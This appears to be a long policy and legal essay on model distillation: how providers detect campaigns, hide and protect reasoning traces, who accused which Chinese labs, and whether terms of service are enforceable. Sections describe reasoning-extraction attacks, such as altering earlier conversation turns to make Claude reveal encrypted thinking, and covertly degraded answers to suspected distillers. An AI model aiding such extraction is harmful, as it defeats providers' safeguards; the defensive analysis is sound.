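Providers see the prompts, answers, payment details and timing of every request. Anthropic based its February 2026 accusations against three Chinese companies on these records, along with IP addresses and reports from other companies. A single request often reveals little. Any customer might send the prompt Anthropic gives as an example, which asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and show its complete reasoning. It becomes suspicious when tens of thousands of variations arrive from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill.

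A provider's logs can show that accounts are working together, and sometimes who controls them, but not how the answers were used afterwards. A company might collect a rival's outputs to compare products and never train on them. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes activity dating from July 2026 as "consistent with adversarial distillation", which is about as much as such logs can establish.

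Outsiders have to take most of this on trust, because the raw logs contain customers' data and publishing them would reveal how the provider detects campaigns. An independent auditor could examine the logs in confidence. If the student is an open-weight model, the provider could add evidence by checking whether it reproduces a watermark, or odd mistakes, from the answers that the suspected accounts received.

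### Hiding the reasoning

Anthropic shows customers at most a summary of Claude's reasoning, and has tested how much this hinders distillation. Xu Chao's *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, published on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, reports that a student trained on Claude Opus 4.8's full traces scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, while one trained on summarised traces scored 71.8%. Without the student's score before distillation, we can't tell what share of the gain the summaries prevented, but 71.8% suggests that a student can still do well without the full traces.

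The effect of removing the teacher's reasoning depends on the skill. When researchers distilled a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters into one with 7 billion, the student trained without the reasoning scored 31.4% on a mathematics benchmark, compared with a baseline of 67.8%, but its ability to write short programs was unaffected. A short program may already contain most of what a student needs to learn, while the final answer to a maths problem contains almost none of it.

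Hiding reasoning traces also hurts honest customers. O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, objects that customers pay for the hidden tokens and need them to supervise agents. A trace isn't always reliable, but it often gives the first sign that an agent has gone wrong, and without it the problem may go unnoticed for longer. Hiding traces also keeps outside researchers from studying some questions. Yamaguchi and colleagues could link refusals by R1's students to the opening sentence of their reasoning only because that reasoning was visible, and nobody outside Anthropic or OpenAI can do the same for those companies' newest models.

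### Keeping hidden reasoning hidden

Hiding a reasoning trace is only useful if customers can't get the model to write it out again. This was a weakness in long conversations, where the model needs its earlier reasoning and customers have to send it back, encrypted, with each new message. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, distillers commonly altered the earlier part of a conversation to make Claude reveal what the encrypted blocks contained.

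Anthropic's software now checks that each block comes back with the same instructions, tools and messages that produced it. If they don't match, the request fails, unless the developer has chosen to let Claude continue without the block. The rule covers all API accounts on Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. On four slightly older models, it covers only accounts created since August 31, 2026, because Anthropic saw the most abuse from new accounts. On several models, a block works only for the account that created it and for linked accounts, which also protects private information in leaked transcripts.

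The change affects developers whose programs shorten old messages, insert reminders or switch tools during a conversation. Anthropic offers replacements for some of these functions and warns that dropping the blocks can greatly increase the number of output tokens, which customers pay for. Researchers can no longer run the useful experiment of changing one earlier message and watching how Claude continues from the same hidden reasoning.

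Anthropic combines this rule with a two-stage classifier that blocks attempts to extract reasoning. Xu reports a false-positive rate below 0.1%, but extraction attempts may also be rare. If they make up one request in 10,000 and the classifier catches them all, a false-positive rate of 0.1% would block about ten honest requests for every real attempt. Since September 24, Anthropic has charged for blocked requests when the safeguard's false-positive rate is below 0.1%, so some honest customers pay for answers they never receive. Anthropic also tightens usage limits on accounts that keep trying to extract reasoning, and it has banned tens of thousands of accounts.

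Early evidence suggests that the new methods cut the data distillers harvest by around 90% to 99%, according to Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026). OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* describes a similar combination of model training, safeguards and enforcement. O’Shei reports that OpenAI's software also discards hidden reasoning when someone edits an earlier message, and that it checks for leaks in what the model sends to outside tools. In OpenAI's own tests, attempts to extract reasoning from earlier prompts succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra.

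Both results are probably real improvements, but they measure different things. OpenAI's figure covers the attacks its testers tried, while Anthropic's covers actual distillers, though presumably only those it can recognise. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) also reports that the drop is in reasoning tokens, which gives little indication of how many ordinary answers distillers still collect.

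A reduction near the bottom of Anthropic's 90% to 99% range might still leave a large campaign with plenty to train on. If Interconnects' estimate of what Moonshot and MiniMax collected from Claude is right, a 90% cut would leave 15 to 40 billion tokens, several times the roughly 4 billion needed to distil R1. A 99% cut would leave 1.5 to 4 billion. This comparison is only a rough guide, because the estimate covers tokens of every kind.

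### Answers that teach less

Another approach is to alter the text so that people can use it but students learn little from it. Savani and colleagues proposed one way to do this in *Antidistillation Sampling* (2025). The provider keeps a small model P as a stand-in for the unknown student and chooses each token v with probability proportional to

$$\exp\left(\frac{1}{\tau}\log p_T(v \mid c) + \lambda\,\Delta(v \mid c)\right), \qquad \Delta(v \mid c) = \nabla \ell \cdot \nabla \log p_P(v \mid c)$$

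Here c is the text so far, τ is the temperature and ℓ is the stand-in's loss on a skill the provider wants to protect. A small training step on token v would change that loss by an amount proportional to Δ, so a positive Δ marks a token that would make the student worse. The added term makes such tokens more likely, according to a reply about the paper on Hugging Face. The teacher's own probabilities keep the text reasonable. Setting λ to zero gives ordinary sampling, and raising it harms the student more but also moves the answer further from what the teacher would have written.

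Savani and colleagues report that such traces teach a student much less while the teacher stays useful. It's less clear how well the method works when the real student differs from the stand-in, or when the distiller filters the data. Simpler alterations have worked poorly. In the experiments with the two Qwen models, paraphrasing the teacher's answers barely harmed the student, and poisoned data mostly made its conversation less fluent without removing the skills. The distiller didn't try to undo either change, which made these conditions easy for the defender.

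Now that the leading providers hide their traces, altered sampling would mainly have to protect the final answers, where a loss of quality would hurt customers most. A related controversy suggests that customers would object. In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with a safeguard that limited its help with developing frontier language models, and users couldn't see when it was active. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* describes outrage from nearly every part of the AI community, though the safeguard wasn't simply a defence against distillation. In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), Anthropic said that invisible safeguards could be narrower and quicker to build, because users can't probe them, but called this "the wrong tradeoff" and apologised. Hidden changes are especially bad for researchers, who may mistake a safeguard for a limit on what the model can do.

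### Identity checks and rival sources

Providers can also make accounts harder to obtain. Anthropic has tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes it says distillers exploited most often to set up fraudulent accounts. It has published no measurement of how much this helped. The burden falls on students, independent researchers and small companies, many of whom have less paperwork to prove their identity than an established business.

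All these measures cost the provider money. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, lists lost revenue and significant engineering costs among the trade-offs Anthropic acknowledged. According to Xu, Anthropic turned away trillions of tokens of paid traffic. A provider under financial pressure might prefer to keep such customers, at least while its competitors do.

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters in July 2026 that technology could solve the problem of distillation, according to Semafor's *OpenAI’s Brockman says distillation is a technical problem* (2026). The results since then support him on hidden reasoning. But Anthropic warns that one company's defences may only send distillers to less protected models, and has urged other developers and cloud platforms to adopt similar defences. Even if they all did, distillers could still turn to open-weight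 models, which don't hide their reasoning.

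## Who has accused whom, and what evidence is public?

OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and the US government have all complained of unauthorised distillation, and every company they have publicly named is Chinese. To prove the charge, an accuser has to show that a company collected a model's outputs and then trained on them. The accusers have published totals and lists of models, mostly about the collection, but almost none of the underlying records. Chinese researchers have published clear evidence of training on American models' outputs, though mostly in smaller projects that did so openly.

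### OpenAI and Google

In January 2025, soon after DeepSeek released R1, OpenAI told the Financial Times it had seen some evidence that DeepSeek distilled its models, but gave no details. DeepSeek's researchers acknowledge that R1's web data contained OpenAI answers. Those answers could explain some resemblance to ChatGPT, but they don't show whether anyone at DeepSeek also collected answers directly from OpenAI.

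OpenAI raised the subject again in February 2026, in a letter to the House Select Committee on China. The letter, as quoted by Defense One (2026), reported evidence "indicative of ongoing attempts by DeepSeek to distill frontier models", both OpenAI's and those of other American labs. In the quoted passage, OpenAI doesn't claim that the attempts succeeded or link any particular DeepSeek model to the outputs.

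The same month, Google Threat Intelligence Group published its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), which describes a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts that tried to make Gemini write out its full reasoning. Customers normally see only a summary. Google inferred from the range of questions that the campaign was trying to copy Gemini's reasoning ability in languages other than English. Google says it recognised the campaign in real time and protected the reasoning traces. If so, the distiller got much less than the number of prompts suggests. Even with full traces, 100,000 examples would be an eighth of what DeepSeek used to train the student models it distilled from R1.

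Google did not name a company or country behind the campaign. It attributed such attempts in general to researchers and private companies around the world, and called the practice intellectual property theft. This is a reminder that Chinese companies aren't the only distillers, but because Google didn't name the accused, they have no chance to reply and outsiders can't check the claim.

### Anthropic's 16 million exchanges

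On February 23, 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the accounts broke its rules whatever the companies did with the answers. The table shows how many exchanges Anthropic attributed to each company and why.

| Company | Exchanges | Skills sought | Grounds for attribution |
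|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, rewriting politically sensitive answers | Request metadata, which Anthropic traced to specific researchers |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, data analysis, computer use, vision | Metadata that matched senior employees' public profiles |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use over many steps | Metadata, technical infrastructure, and timing that fitted its public product plans |

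MiniMax accounts for almost 80% of the total and DeepSeek, the best known of the three, for less than 1%. Lambert suspects that DeepSeek used its small sample for a training experiment or to get an internal model started.

The 16 million exchanges average roughly 700 per account. A programmer who works with Claude all day could reach that number without distilling anything, so the volume per account is weak evidence of distillation. Anthropic's case depends on signs that the accounts were coordinated, such as shared payment methods and synchronized requests.

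The evidence against MiniMax is the most telling, because Anthropic noticed the campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new version of Claude within 24 hours of its launch. A distiller would have good reason to do that, but so would engineers who wanted the best available coding assistant. Anthropic says, however, that the prompts didn't look like normal use.

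Anthropic wrote that it was publishing its findings "to make the evidence available", but it released only totals, conclusions and one approximate example of a prompt, so nobody outside the company can recalculate the figures. The figures also depend on how well Anthropic separated distillation from other traffic, which it says resellers mixed together. Anthropic competes with the companies it accused, and in the same post it used the campaigns to argue for export controls. These are good reasons to want an independent check, though they don't make the figures wrong. Anthropic has also accused Alibaba of running the largest campaign against Claude, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*.

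### From a White House memo to a list of models

The White House took up the complaint on April 23, 2026, when Michael Kratsios sent the heads of federal departments a memo known as NSTM-4. He wrote that foreign entities, mainly in China, were running "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American frontier models (Digital Policy Alert, *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum*, 2026). He named no companies in the memo. The State Department then accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax in a cable, according to TechRadar's *‘Extraction and distillation’*. Anthropic had named the same three in February, so the cable isn't necessarily separate evidence against them.

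A much more detailed accusation followed on September 8, when the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued a joint advisory (AA26-251A) against six Chinese companies. The agencies accept that distillation is a valid training method, but say these companies extracted billions of tokens from American models and made the practice the core of their development strategy. The table draws on SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) and CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*.

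| Company | Alleged teachers | Alleged use |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Four Claude models, Gemini 2.5 previews, several GPT-4 variants, GPT-5, Grok 4 | Training R1 and V3 |
| Moonshot | 18 American models, including GPT-4o and Claude Fable 5 | Training Kimi K2 and K3 |
| Alibaba | Claude, GPT-5 | Improving Qwen at customer service and agentic work |
| MiniMax | Claude Code, Claude Sonnet and Opus, Gemini | Training M2 |
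| StepFun | Claude Opus, Sonnet and Haiku 4.5, several GPT-5 variants | Improving Step 4 at coding and agentic work |
| Z.ai | GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 | Developing step-by-step reasoning |

The dates in DeepSeek's row don't fit together. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025. Of the alleged teachers, only GPT-4 variants existed by then. The oldest of the four Claude models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, came out in February 2025, and GPT-5 came out that August. The Claude models and GPT-5 could have helped train the updated versions that DeepSeek released later in 2025, but not the original V3 and R1. The agencies may have meant the whole series under each name, but if they didn't, this part of the accusation is wrong.

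DeepSeek estimated that training V3 cost about $5.6 million. The agencies also call this estimate misleading because it leaves out data acquired through distillation. DeepSeek never presented the figure as a full cost, and *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) points out that it already excluded earlier research and experiments.

The missing data may not have cost DeepSeek much anyway. At $15 per million output tokens, Moonshot's price for Kimi K3, the 4 billion tokens that Epoch AI thinks it takes to distil R1 would cost $60,000. The agencies may instead have had in mind what the American companies spent to build the teachers, but SecureWorld notes that they gave no cost estimate of their own.

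It's unclear how much of the advisory is new evidence. Some of it closely matches Anthropic's February post, including MiniMax's switch to a new Claude model within 24 hours, so the agencies probably relied partly on what Anthropic told them. But the advisory also describes how the companies checked the quality of the answers they collected. A provider's logs wouldn't normally show that, which suggests the agencies had other sources too.

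The agencies' only statement about the Chinese state's role was that the companies acted "likely with Chinese government awareness". SecureWorld found no direct evidence in the advisory that Beijing directed the campaigns.

The agencies advise American providers to subtly alter the answers they give suspected distillers without telling them, but to inform legitimate researchers of any change. The Next Web objects that ordinary customers who were wrongly suspected would get worse answers and have no way to find out. Outsiders' inability to check accusations would then be a practical problem for customers as well as for the Chinese companies.

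### Did Claude Fable 5 teach Kimi K3?

Moonshot's Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, is the most disputed case. At its launch, Moonshot said K3 performed competitively with Claude Fable 5, then the most advanced widely available model (Gordon, 2026, *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory*). On July 22, Kratsios accused Moonshot on X of "large-scale, covert industrial distillation" of American models, including Fable 5. The agencies repeated the charge in their September advisory and, according to Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns*, described the Fable data used for K3 as "significant".

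Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, replied sarcastically that Moonshot must have trained a new frontier model in 15 days, since Fable went public on July 1 and K3 launched on July 15 (quoted in Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*). Lambert seriously argues that the timing left Fable 5 little chance to affect K3.

Xian's dates leave out Fable's first release.

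| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| June 9 | Anthropic releases Fable 5 |
| June 12 | The US government forces Anthropic to withdraw it |
| July 1 | Fable 5 returns |
| July 16 | Moonshot launches Kimi K3 |
| July 27 | Moonshot publishes K3's parameters and technical report |

Nolan (2026), *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*, reports the June release, and Schenck (2026), *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back, and that's no fairy tale*, reports the July return. Fable 5 was available for about 18 of the 37 days between its first release and K3's launch, with three in June and 15 in July.

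That was long enough to collect a useful dataset. Suppose Moonshot wanted 4 billion tokens, the amount in Epoch AI's estimate for R1. Gathering them over 15 days would take about 3,100 tokens a second. If each conversation produced 33 tokens a second, roughly the speed of K3's paid service, Moonshot would need fewer than 100 running at once. Finishing in the three days in June would take about 470. Both numbers are small compared with the thousands of accounts Anthropic describes.

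Using the data takes longer. Notes on K3's technical report, published on Hugging Face as *Kimi K3*, outline its post-training. Moonshot first fine-tuned the model, then used reinforcement learning to produce nine specialists, and combined them through on-policy distillation. Fable's answers would have been most useful in the fine-tuning, before the reinforcement learning. If Moonshot collected them in June, it had about five weeks for everything else and would probably have had to repeat work already done. If it waited until July, it had two weeks at most.

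Moonshot was also testing K3 during those two weeks. Its model card, *Kimi K3*, includes a coding test based on tasks as they stood on July 9. The test also includes Fable 5, which Moonshot apparently ran itself. If so, Moonshot or someone working for it had access to Fable 5 before K3's launch. But running a rival's model on a benchmark is common and doesn't show that Moonshot trained on the answers.

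Lambert is probably right that Fable 5 contributed little to K3, but the dates can't rule out a small contribution. Moonshot could have added some Fable data in a late round of fine-tuning to improve a few skills. "Significant" might also refer to how much data Moonshot collected rather than how much K3 improved. The agencies could narrow the dispute by publishing the number and dates of requests to Fable 5.

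Xian's reply doesn't address the other 17 models on the agencies' list. Almost five months before K3's launch, Anthropic had already attributed 3.4 million exchanges with older Claude models to Moonshot.

A White House official also said that Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips to build K3, but Nvidia's chief executive disputed this (Stan, 2026, *White House*). If the official is right, the chips could also help explain K3's strength, so its benchmark scores would be weaker evidence of distillation.

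### What Chinese researchers publish openly

Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese documents, including papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government records. AsiaOne reports that they show distillation of American models spreading from academic experiments into industry. In the best-documented case, described in a November 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University translated o1's answers with GPT-4o mini and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. In a February 2026 paper, researchers at the same university and the delivery company Meituan had GPT-4o write plans for teams of AI agents, then trained a smaller model to make such plans.

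This is better evidence of training than anything the American companies have released, because the researchers name the teacher, the student and often the size of the dataset. But it isn't evidence of a covert campaign, since they published under their own names and described their methods. Some of these projects may still have broken OpenAI's terms, because publishing a paper doesn't give researchers permission to train on the outputs. We also can't infer what DeepSeek or Moonshot put into a flagship model from a university's experiment with 10,750 examples.

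The Shanghai researchers themselves warned that relying too heavily on distillation could stifle original work and leave developers waiting for breakthroughs by the companies they copied. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation attracts teams with little computing power because they can pay once for an expensive answer and reuse it many times.

The Chinese government encourages distillation in general. In January 2026, eight government agencies issued a policy package on AI in manufacturing that supports it, mainly to make AI cheaper for factories. According to Reuters, Chinese government documents don't instruct companies to distil American models. This is consistent with the agencies' cautious wording about "awareness".

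Some of the published research has military aims. Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese research details distillation for military use* describes work by researchers linked to the People's Liberation Army, the defence industry and the Chinese Academy of Sciences. It reports that Chinese organisations already use distilled models, or have proposed using them, for surveillance and for military and cyber operations. Jamestown interprets this as a deliberate effort to copy the skills where American labs have the clearest lead. The evidence gives American officials more reason to worry about how distilled skills are used, but it doesn't show that the six companies in the advisory carried out the campaigns attributed to them.

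### China's defence and the double standard

Chinese officials defend distillation as a standard technique. An American official told Reuters that, at talks in Chengdu in July 2026, Chinese officials said they were open to acting against conduct that amounted to intellectual property theft, but made no specific commitments. In September, Liu Chang, a spokesman for the Chinese embassy, called the advisory a deliberate attack on China's AI development. None of the six companies answered The Next Web's requests for comment, and Alibaba, Meituan and Shanghai Jiao Tong University didn't respond to Reuters.

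Distillation is a common technique, but saying so doesn't answer the agencies, which accept the technique and object to taking a rival's outputs on a huge scale against the rival's terms of service. That defense is stronger against officials who treat distillation itself as theft. After Kratsios accused Moonshot of "stealing proprietary US technology", AI experts quoted by Shen called the charges political and reckless and pointed out that nobody holds copyright in a model's output.

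The charge of a double standard is stronger. CyberScoop points out that American AI companies face lawsuits from artists, authors and media organisations for training on their work without permission. A company that takes text from millions of writers and then forbids others to learn from its own model's text is in an awkward position. Still, both practices could be wrong, and how American companies treat authors has no bearing on whether Moonshot distilled Claude.

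American companies also train on Chinese models' outputs. Nvidia fine-tuned its Llama-Nemotron models partly on reasoning traces from DeepSeek's R1 and released the data. Thinking Machines Lab used Alibaba's Qwen3-32B as a teacher in its experiments with on-policy distillation. Both teachers are open-weight models whose licences allow such use.

Evidence against an American company would have to show that it trained on a closed rival's outputs in breach of the rival's terms. Google reported extraction attempts by private companies "all over the world", which may include some American ones, but it didn't name the companies. A provider may be less willing to accuse a domestic competitor or a customer than a Chinese lab that it isn't allowed to serve. The lack of named American offenders is therefore weak evidence that there are none.

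### What outsiders can check

Anyone can check release dates, read the papers that Reuters found and, for the open-weight models, examine the student directly. Lv (2026), in *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*, reports that Moonshot released K3's full parameters, so researchers can compare K3's unusual mistakes with those of its alleged teachers. It would be difficult to tell whether K3 learned a habit from Fable 5 or from an older Claude model, since those models probably share many habits.

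Company reports can also help if they say where the training data came from. *Kimi K2* (Kimi Team, 2025) describes a large-scale system for producing synthetic examples of agentic work. A model must write these examples, but it can be the developer's own, so this system neither supports nor refutes the claim that GPT-4o helped train K2.

The account records remain private, but for K3 a modest disclosure from each side would help. Anthropic could publish the daily number of suspected Moonshot requests to Fable 5 from June 9 to July 16, which would reveal little about its customers or detection methods. Moonshot could list the models that generated K3's fine-tuning data and give the date it stopped adding to that data.

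## What do providers' terms forbid, and can they be enforced?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all forbid customers from using their models' outputs to build competing models. A provider can close the account of anyone who does this, but a court might not stop the customer or award damages. The terms bind only people who agreed to them, and US copyright law may override some of those agreements. As of early December 2026, no provider appears to have sued over unauthorised distillation, so lawyers have to reason from cases about song lyrics, scraped websites and phone directories.

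### What counts as competing

*The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2025), by the computer scientist Peter Henderson and the law professor Mark Lemley, collects many of these clauses and examines the legal arguments for enforcing them. The table combines their collection with OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which apply to individuals, and its *Services Agreement*, which applies to businesses.

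| Provider | Document | What the customer may not do |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Consumer terms, January 2026 | Use outputs "to develop models that compete with OpenAI" |
| OpenAI | Business agreement, May 2025 | Use outputs to develop AI models that compete with its products, "except for a Permitted Exception" |
| Anthropic | Consumer terms, May 2024 | Develop competing products or services, including by training AI models |
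| Google | Gemini API terms, February 2025 | Develop models that compete with its services, or extract or replicate the underlying models |
| Microsoft | Services agreement, July 2024 | Use its AI services, or data from them, to improve any other AI service |
| Meta | Llama 2 licence, July 2023 | Use outputs to improve any other large language model |

OpenAI's consumer terms don't define "compete". OpenAI sells models that can do almost any task involving text, so a broad reading would cover most models anyone might want to sell. Anthropic's clause is ambiguous in another way, because it gives training "any" AI model as an example of developing a competing product. AsiaOne describes it as a restriction on competing systems, which seems the more natural reading. Microsoft's ban applies whether or not the other service competes.

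The exceptions are narrow. OpenAI's *Business Terms* (2023) let customers fine-tune OpenAI's models through its service. They also let customers train models that sort or classify data, if they kept those models to themselves. OpenAI's basic rule has hardly changed since March 2023, but Meta dropped its ban with Llama 3.1 in July 2024 and asked only that the names of derived models begin with "Llama".

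OpenAI gives customers whatever rights it has in the outputs. Anthropic's 2024 terms did the same, but only for customers who complied with them. A customer can own an output and still be bound by a promise about how to use it, so these clauses don't conflict with the bans.

Licences for open-weight models vary too. The licences for DeepSeek's R1 and Alibaba's Qwen3-32B allow distillation, and Google claims no rights in the outputs of its Gemma models. But Stability AI's licence for Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, an image generator, forbids using its outputs to create or improve another foundation model.

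### Who has agreed to the terms?

US courts consider how a website obtained its users' agreement. Henderson and Lemley describe three designs that a federal appeals court distinguished in *Chabolla v. ClassPass* (2025). Terms that users must click to accept bind them, terms merely linked somewhere on a page don't, and a notice beside a sign-in button may or may not. Anthropic makes new customers accept its terms, so someone who opens thousands of accounts under false names has probably agreed to the terms with each one.

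If a reseller opened the account, the lab that received the answers may never have accepted the provider's terms. To sue the lab, the provider would then have to show that the reseller was acting for the lab, or find a claim other than breach of contract.

A developer who finds a model's answers on the web hasn't agreed to its provider's terms. Suppose Moonshot did train Kimi K3 on Claude's answers, as US agencies allege. An American start-up that trains its own model on K3's outputs would have to follow Moonshot's licence, but Anthropic's terms for Claude's outputs wouldn't obviously apply. The start-up's model could therefore inherit some of Claude's characteristics without the start-up breaking a contract.

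### Can copyright law override the contract?

Contract claims arise under state law, but the federal Copyright Act overrides state-law rights that are equivalent to copyright. This rule, called pre-emption, prevents states from recreating protections Congress chose not to grant. A state claim usually survives if it requires an extra element that makes it different in kind from a copyright claim.

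Courts disagree about whether a customer's agreement makes a contract claim different enough from a copyright claim to be enforced. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), a man bought a phone directory on disc and put it to commercial use, which its licence forbade. The Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court in Chicago, enforced the licence because a contract, unlike copyright, binds only the people who accept it. In *ML Genius v. Google* (2022), the Second Circuit in New York ruled the other way. Genius, a website where fans transcribe song lyrics, accused Google of breaching its terms by copying the transcriptions. Genius didn't own the lyrics, and the judges held that it was trying to control copying, which is a matter for copyright law.

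Henderson and Lemley consider the Genius case almost identical to distillation. Like Genius, a provider doesn't own the text in question, which its model writes, but it wants to control what others make from that text.

Under OpenAI's terms, lawsuits go to courts in San Francisco, where the law is unsettled. An important ruling there is *X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024). Bright Data had collected public posts from the social network X and sold them, against X's terms. Judge William Alsup held that copyright law overrode X's claims, for three reasons:

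- X's users had let it display their posts but hadn't given it the right to stop others from copying them.
- Enforcing the terms would have taken away the defence of fair use, which permits some copying without the owner's consent.
- X would have gained control over material that Congress meant to leave free for everyone.

The second reason has support in the Copyright Act. As *Contractual Override* (2025) points out, the Act makes an owner's exclusive rights subject to a list of exceptions, including fair use. Henderson and Lemley argue that bans on distillation fail for all three of Alsup's reasons.

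There are good replies to this argument. Anyone could read the posts that Bright Data collected, while an answer from Claude doesn't exist until a customer asks for it, usually under terms the customer has accepted. Alsup also said he wasn't dealing with a contract negotiated between two sophisticated parties, and a large company that signs an agreement with OpenAI is much closer to that situation than an ordinary user of X is.

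A provider could also argue that its ban concerns learning rather than copying. McCabe (2026) writes in *Shadow Derivatives* that lasting advantage in AI comes less from any single output than from the learning that accumulates through training and use. This distinction makes a distillation claim look less like a copyright claim. But a developer has to copy the answers into a dataset before a student can learn from them, so a court that followed the Genius ruling might still treat the two claims as equivalent.

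The doubt about authorship could help a provider's contract claim. Pre-emption extends to some material that copyright doesn't protect, such as facts in a book, because a book is the kind of work that copyright covers. When Henderson and Lemley wrote, no court had decided whether text without a human author also counts as that kind of work. They expect it does. If it doesn't, the provider has no copyright claim, but copyright law might not override its contract.

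Courts might also refuse to enforce the bans because they restrain competition. Henderson and Lemley note that California, whose law governs OpenAI's terms, voids agreements not to compete. The rule is less strict for agreements between businesses, because California's Supreme Court held in *Ixchel v. Biogen* (2020) that judges must weigh a restraint's benefits against its harm to competition. OpenAI's ban has no time limit, which makes it harder to defend.

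"Mirage" is therefore too strong a word, at least for a business that signed a contract and paid for access. Henderson and Lemley accept that some terms might be enforceable against customers who actually agreed to them, especially in the Seventh Circuit. Their case against enforcement is much stronger when users never clicked to accept the terms, and strongest when the developer never dealt with the provider.

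European law may favor providers more. In *Ryanair v. PR Aviation* (2015), the EU's Court of Justice considered a price-comparison site that had taken flight data from Ryanair's website, where visitors had to tick a box accepting its terms. The court held that EU database law doesn't stop owners from restricting the use of a database by contract when neither copyright nor the EU's special database right protects it. National contract and competition law would still apply.

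### Claims that don't depend on the contract

A provider could sue people who never agreed to its terms if it owned the copyright in its model's answers, but the US Copyright Office requires a human author. In January 2025 the Office concluded that prompts alone don't give a user enough control to count as the author. If anyone has added enough to an answer to own it, it is probably the customer. Copyright in the teacher's parameters, if it exists at all, wouldn't help the provider because the student doesn't copy them.

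Trade-secret law bars people from using improper means to acquire information that its owner keeps secret. A model's answers are hard to protect this way because any customer can get them and US law expressly allows reverse engineering. Hidden reasoning traces are stronger candidates because providers encrypt them and block attempts to extract them. The federal statute lists misrepresentation among the improper means, so using false accounts could count.

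A provider's training data might also qualify as a trade secret. Helen Toner, who leads a policy research centre at Georgetown University, raised this possibility in April 2026 in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*. She wrote that if distillation let a company recreate a competitor's training data, it might count as acquiring trade secrets by improper means (Toner, 2026).

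*Compulife v. Newman* (2020) gives some support to this idea. A competitor used a program to collect millions of life-insurance quotes from a public website. Anyone could look up a single quote, but the appeals court held that taking so many might amount to misappropriating the secret database behind them. A distiller also gathers many answers that are individually available. The comparison is weaker if the student learns only a general skill, because the competitor ended up with much of the database itself.

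*You wouldn’t steal a car or clone Claude* (Jenkins, 2026) connects Anthropic's accusations with laws including the EU's trade-secrets directive. The directive allows people to study and test a product they lawfully hold, unless they have a valid legal duty not to. A provider's claim in Europe might therefore depend on whether its contractual ban is valid.

Computer-access law is a poor fit for most breaches of terms. The US Supreme Court held in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) that people don't break the federal hacking statute merely by misusing information they are allowed to reach. Henderson and Lemley argue that someone who prompts a model to produce an answer its developer wanted to block doesn't break it either. Returning after a ban carries more legal risk. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), an appeals court found that a company's access was unauthorised when it kept using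 Facebook's site after Facebook had told it to stop and blocked its internet addresses. A distiller that opens new accounts under false names after a ban might face a similar claim.

Another federal statute forbids bypassing technical controls on access to copyrighted works. *Ziff Davis v OpenAI key copyright litigation ruling* (Sookman, 2025) reports that in December 2025 a New York judge rejected a claim that OpenAI had bypassed such a control by ignoring robots.txt, a file website owners use to ask automated programs to stay away. Encryption is much more plausibly a control than robots.txt is, but a reasoning trace probably has no human author and so no copyright to protect.

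### Why has nobody sued?

Anthropic hadn't announced a lawsuit the day after it accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off*), and no later one seems to be public. In the nearest case, Fastcase, a legal research company, sued Alexi for using its licensed data in a competing AI product. Proskauer's *Data License Restrictions in the AI Spotlight* reports that the claims include breach of contract and misappropriation of trade secrets. Alexi replied that the licence was never meant to exclude this use. The dispute could show how judges interpret a ban on competing uses, but it concerns a licence between two companies, not standard terms for millions of customers.

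Even a provider that won its case might recover little. Under OpenAI's business agreement, a customer that breaks the ban can owe lost profits, but its total liability can't exceed what it paid in the previous 12 months unless it was grossly negligent or acted wilfully. A lab that had paid $60,000 in that period would owe at most $60,000 for an innocent mistake. The limit probably wouldn't apply to secret distillation through false accounts, but OpenAI would still have to prove how much business it had lost because of the student, and how much of the student's success came from the copied answers. Nobody has found a reliable way to measure how much the copied answers contributed.

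Most disputes under OpenAI's terms go to private arbitration, where a ruling creates no precedent. The consumer terms make an exception for court orders to stop unauthorised use. Such an order would be hard to enforce against a company in China. An arbitrator's award might be easier to enforce, since China has joined the international convention on such awards.

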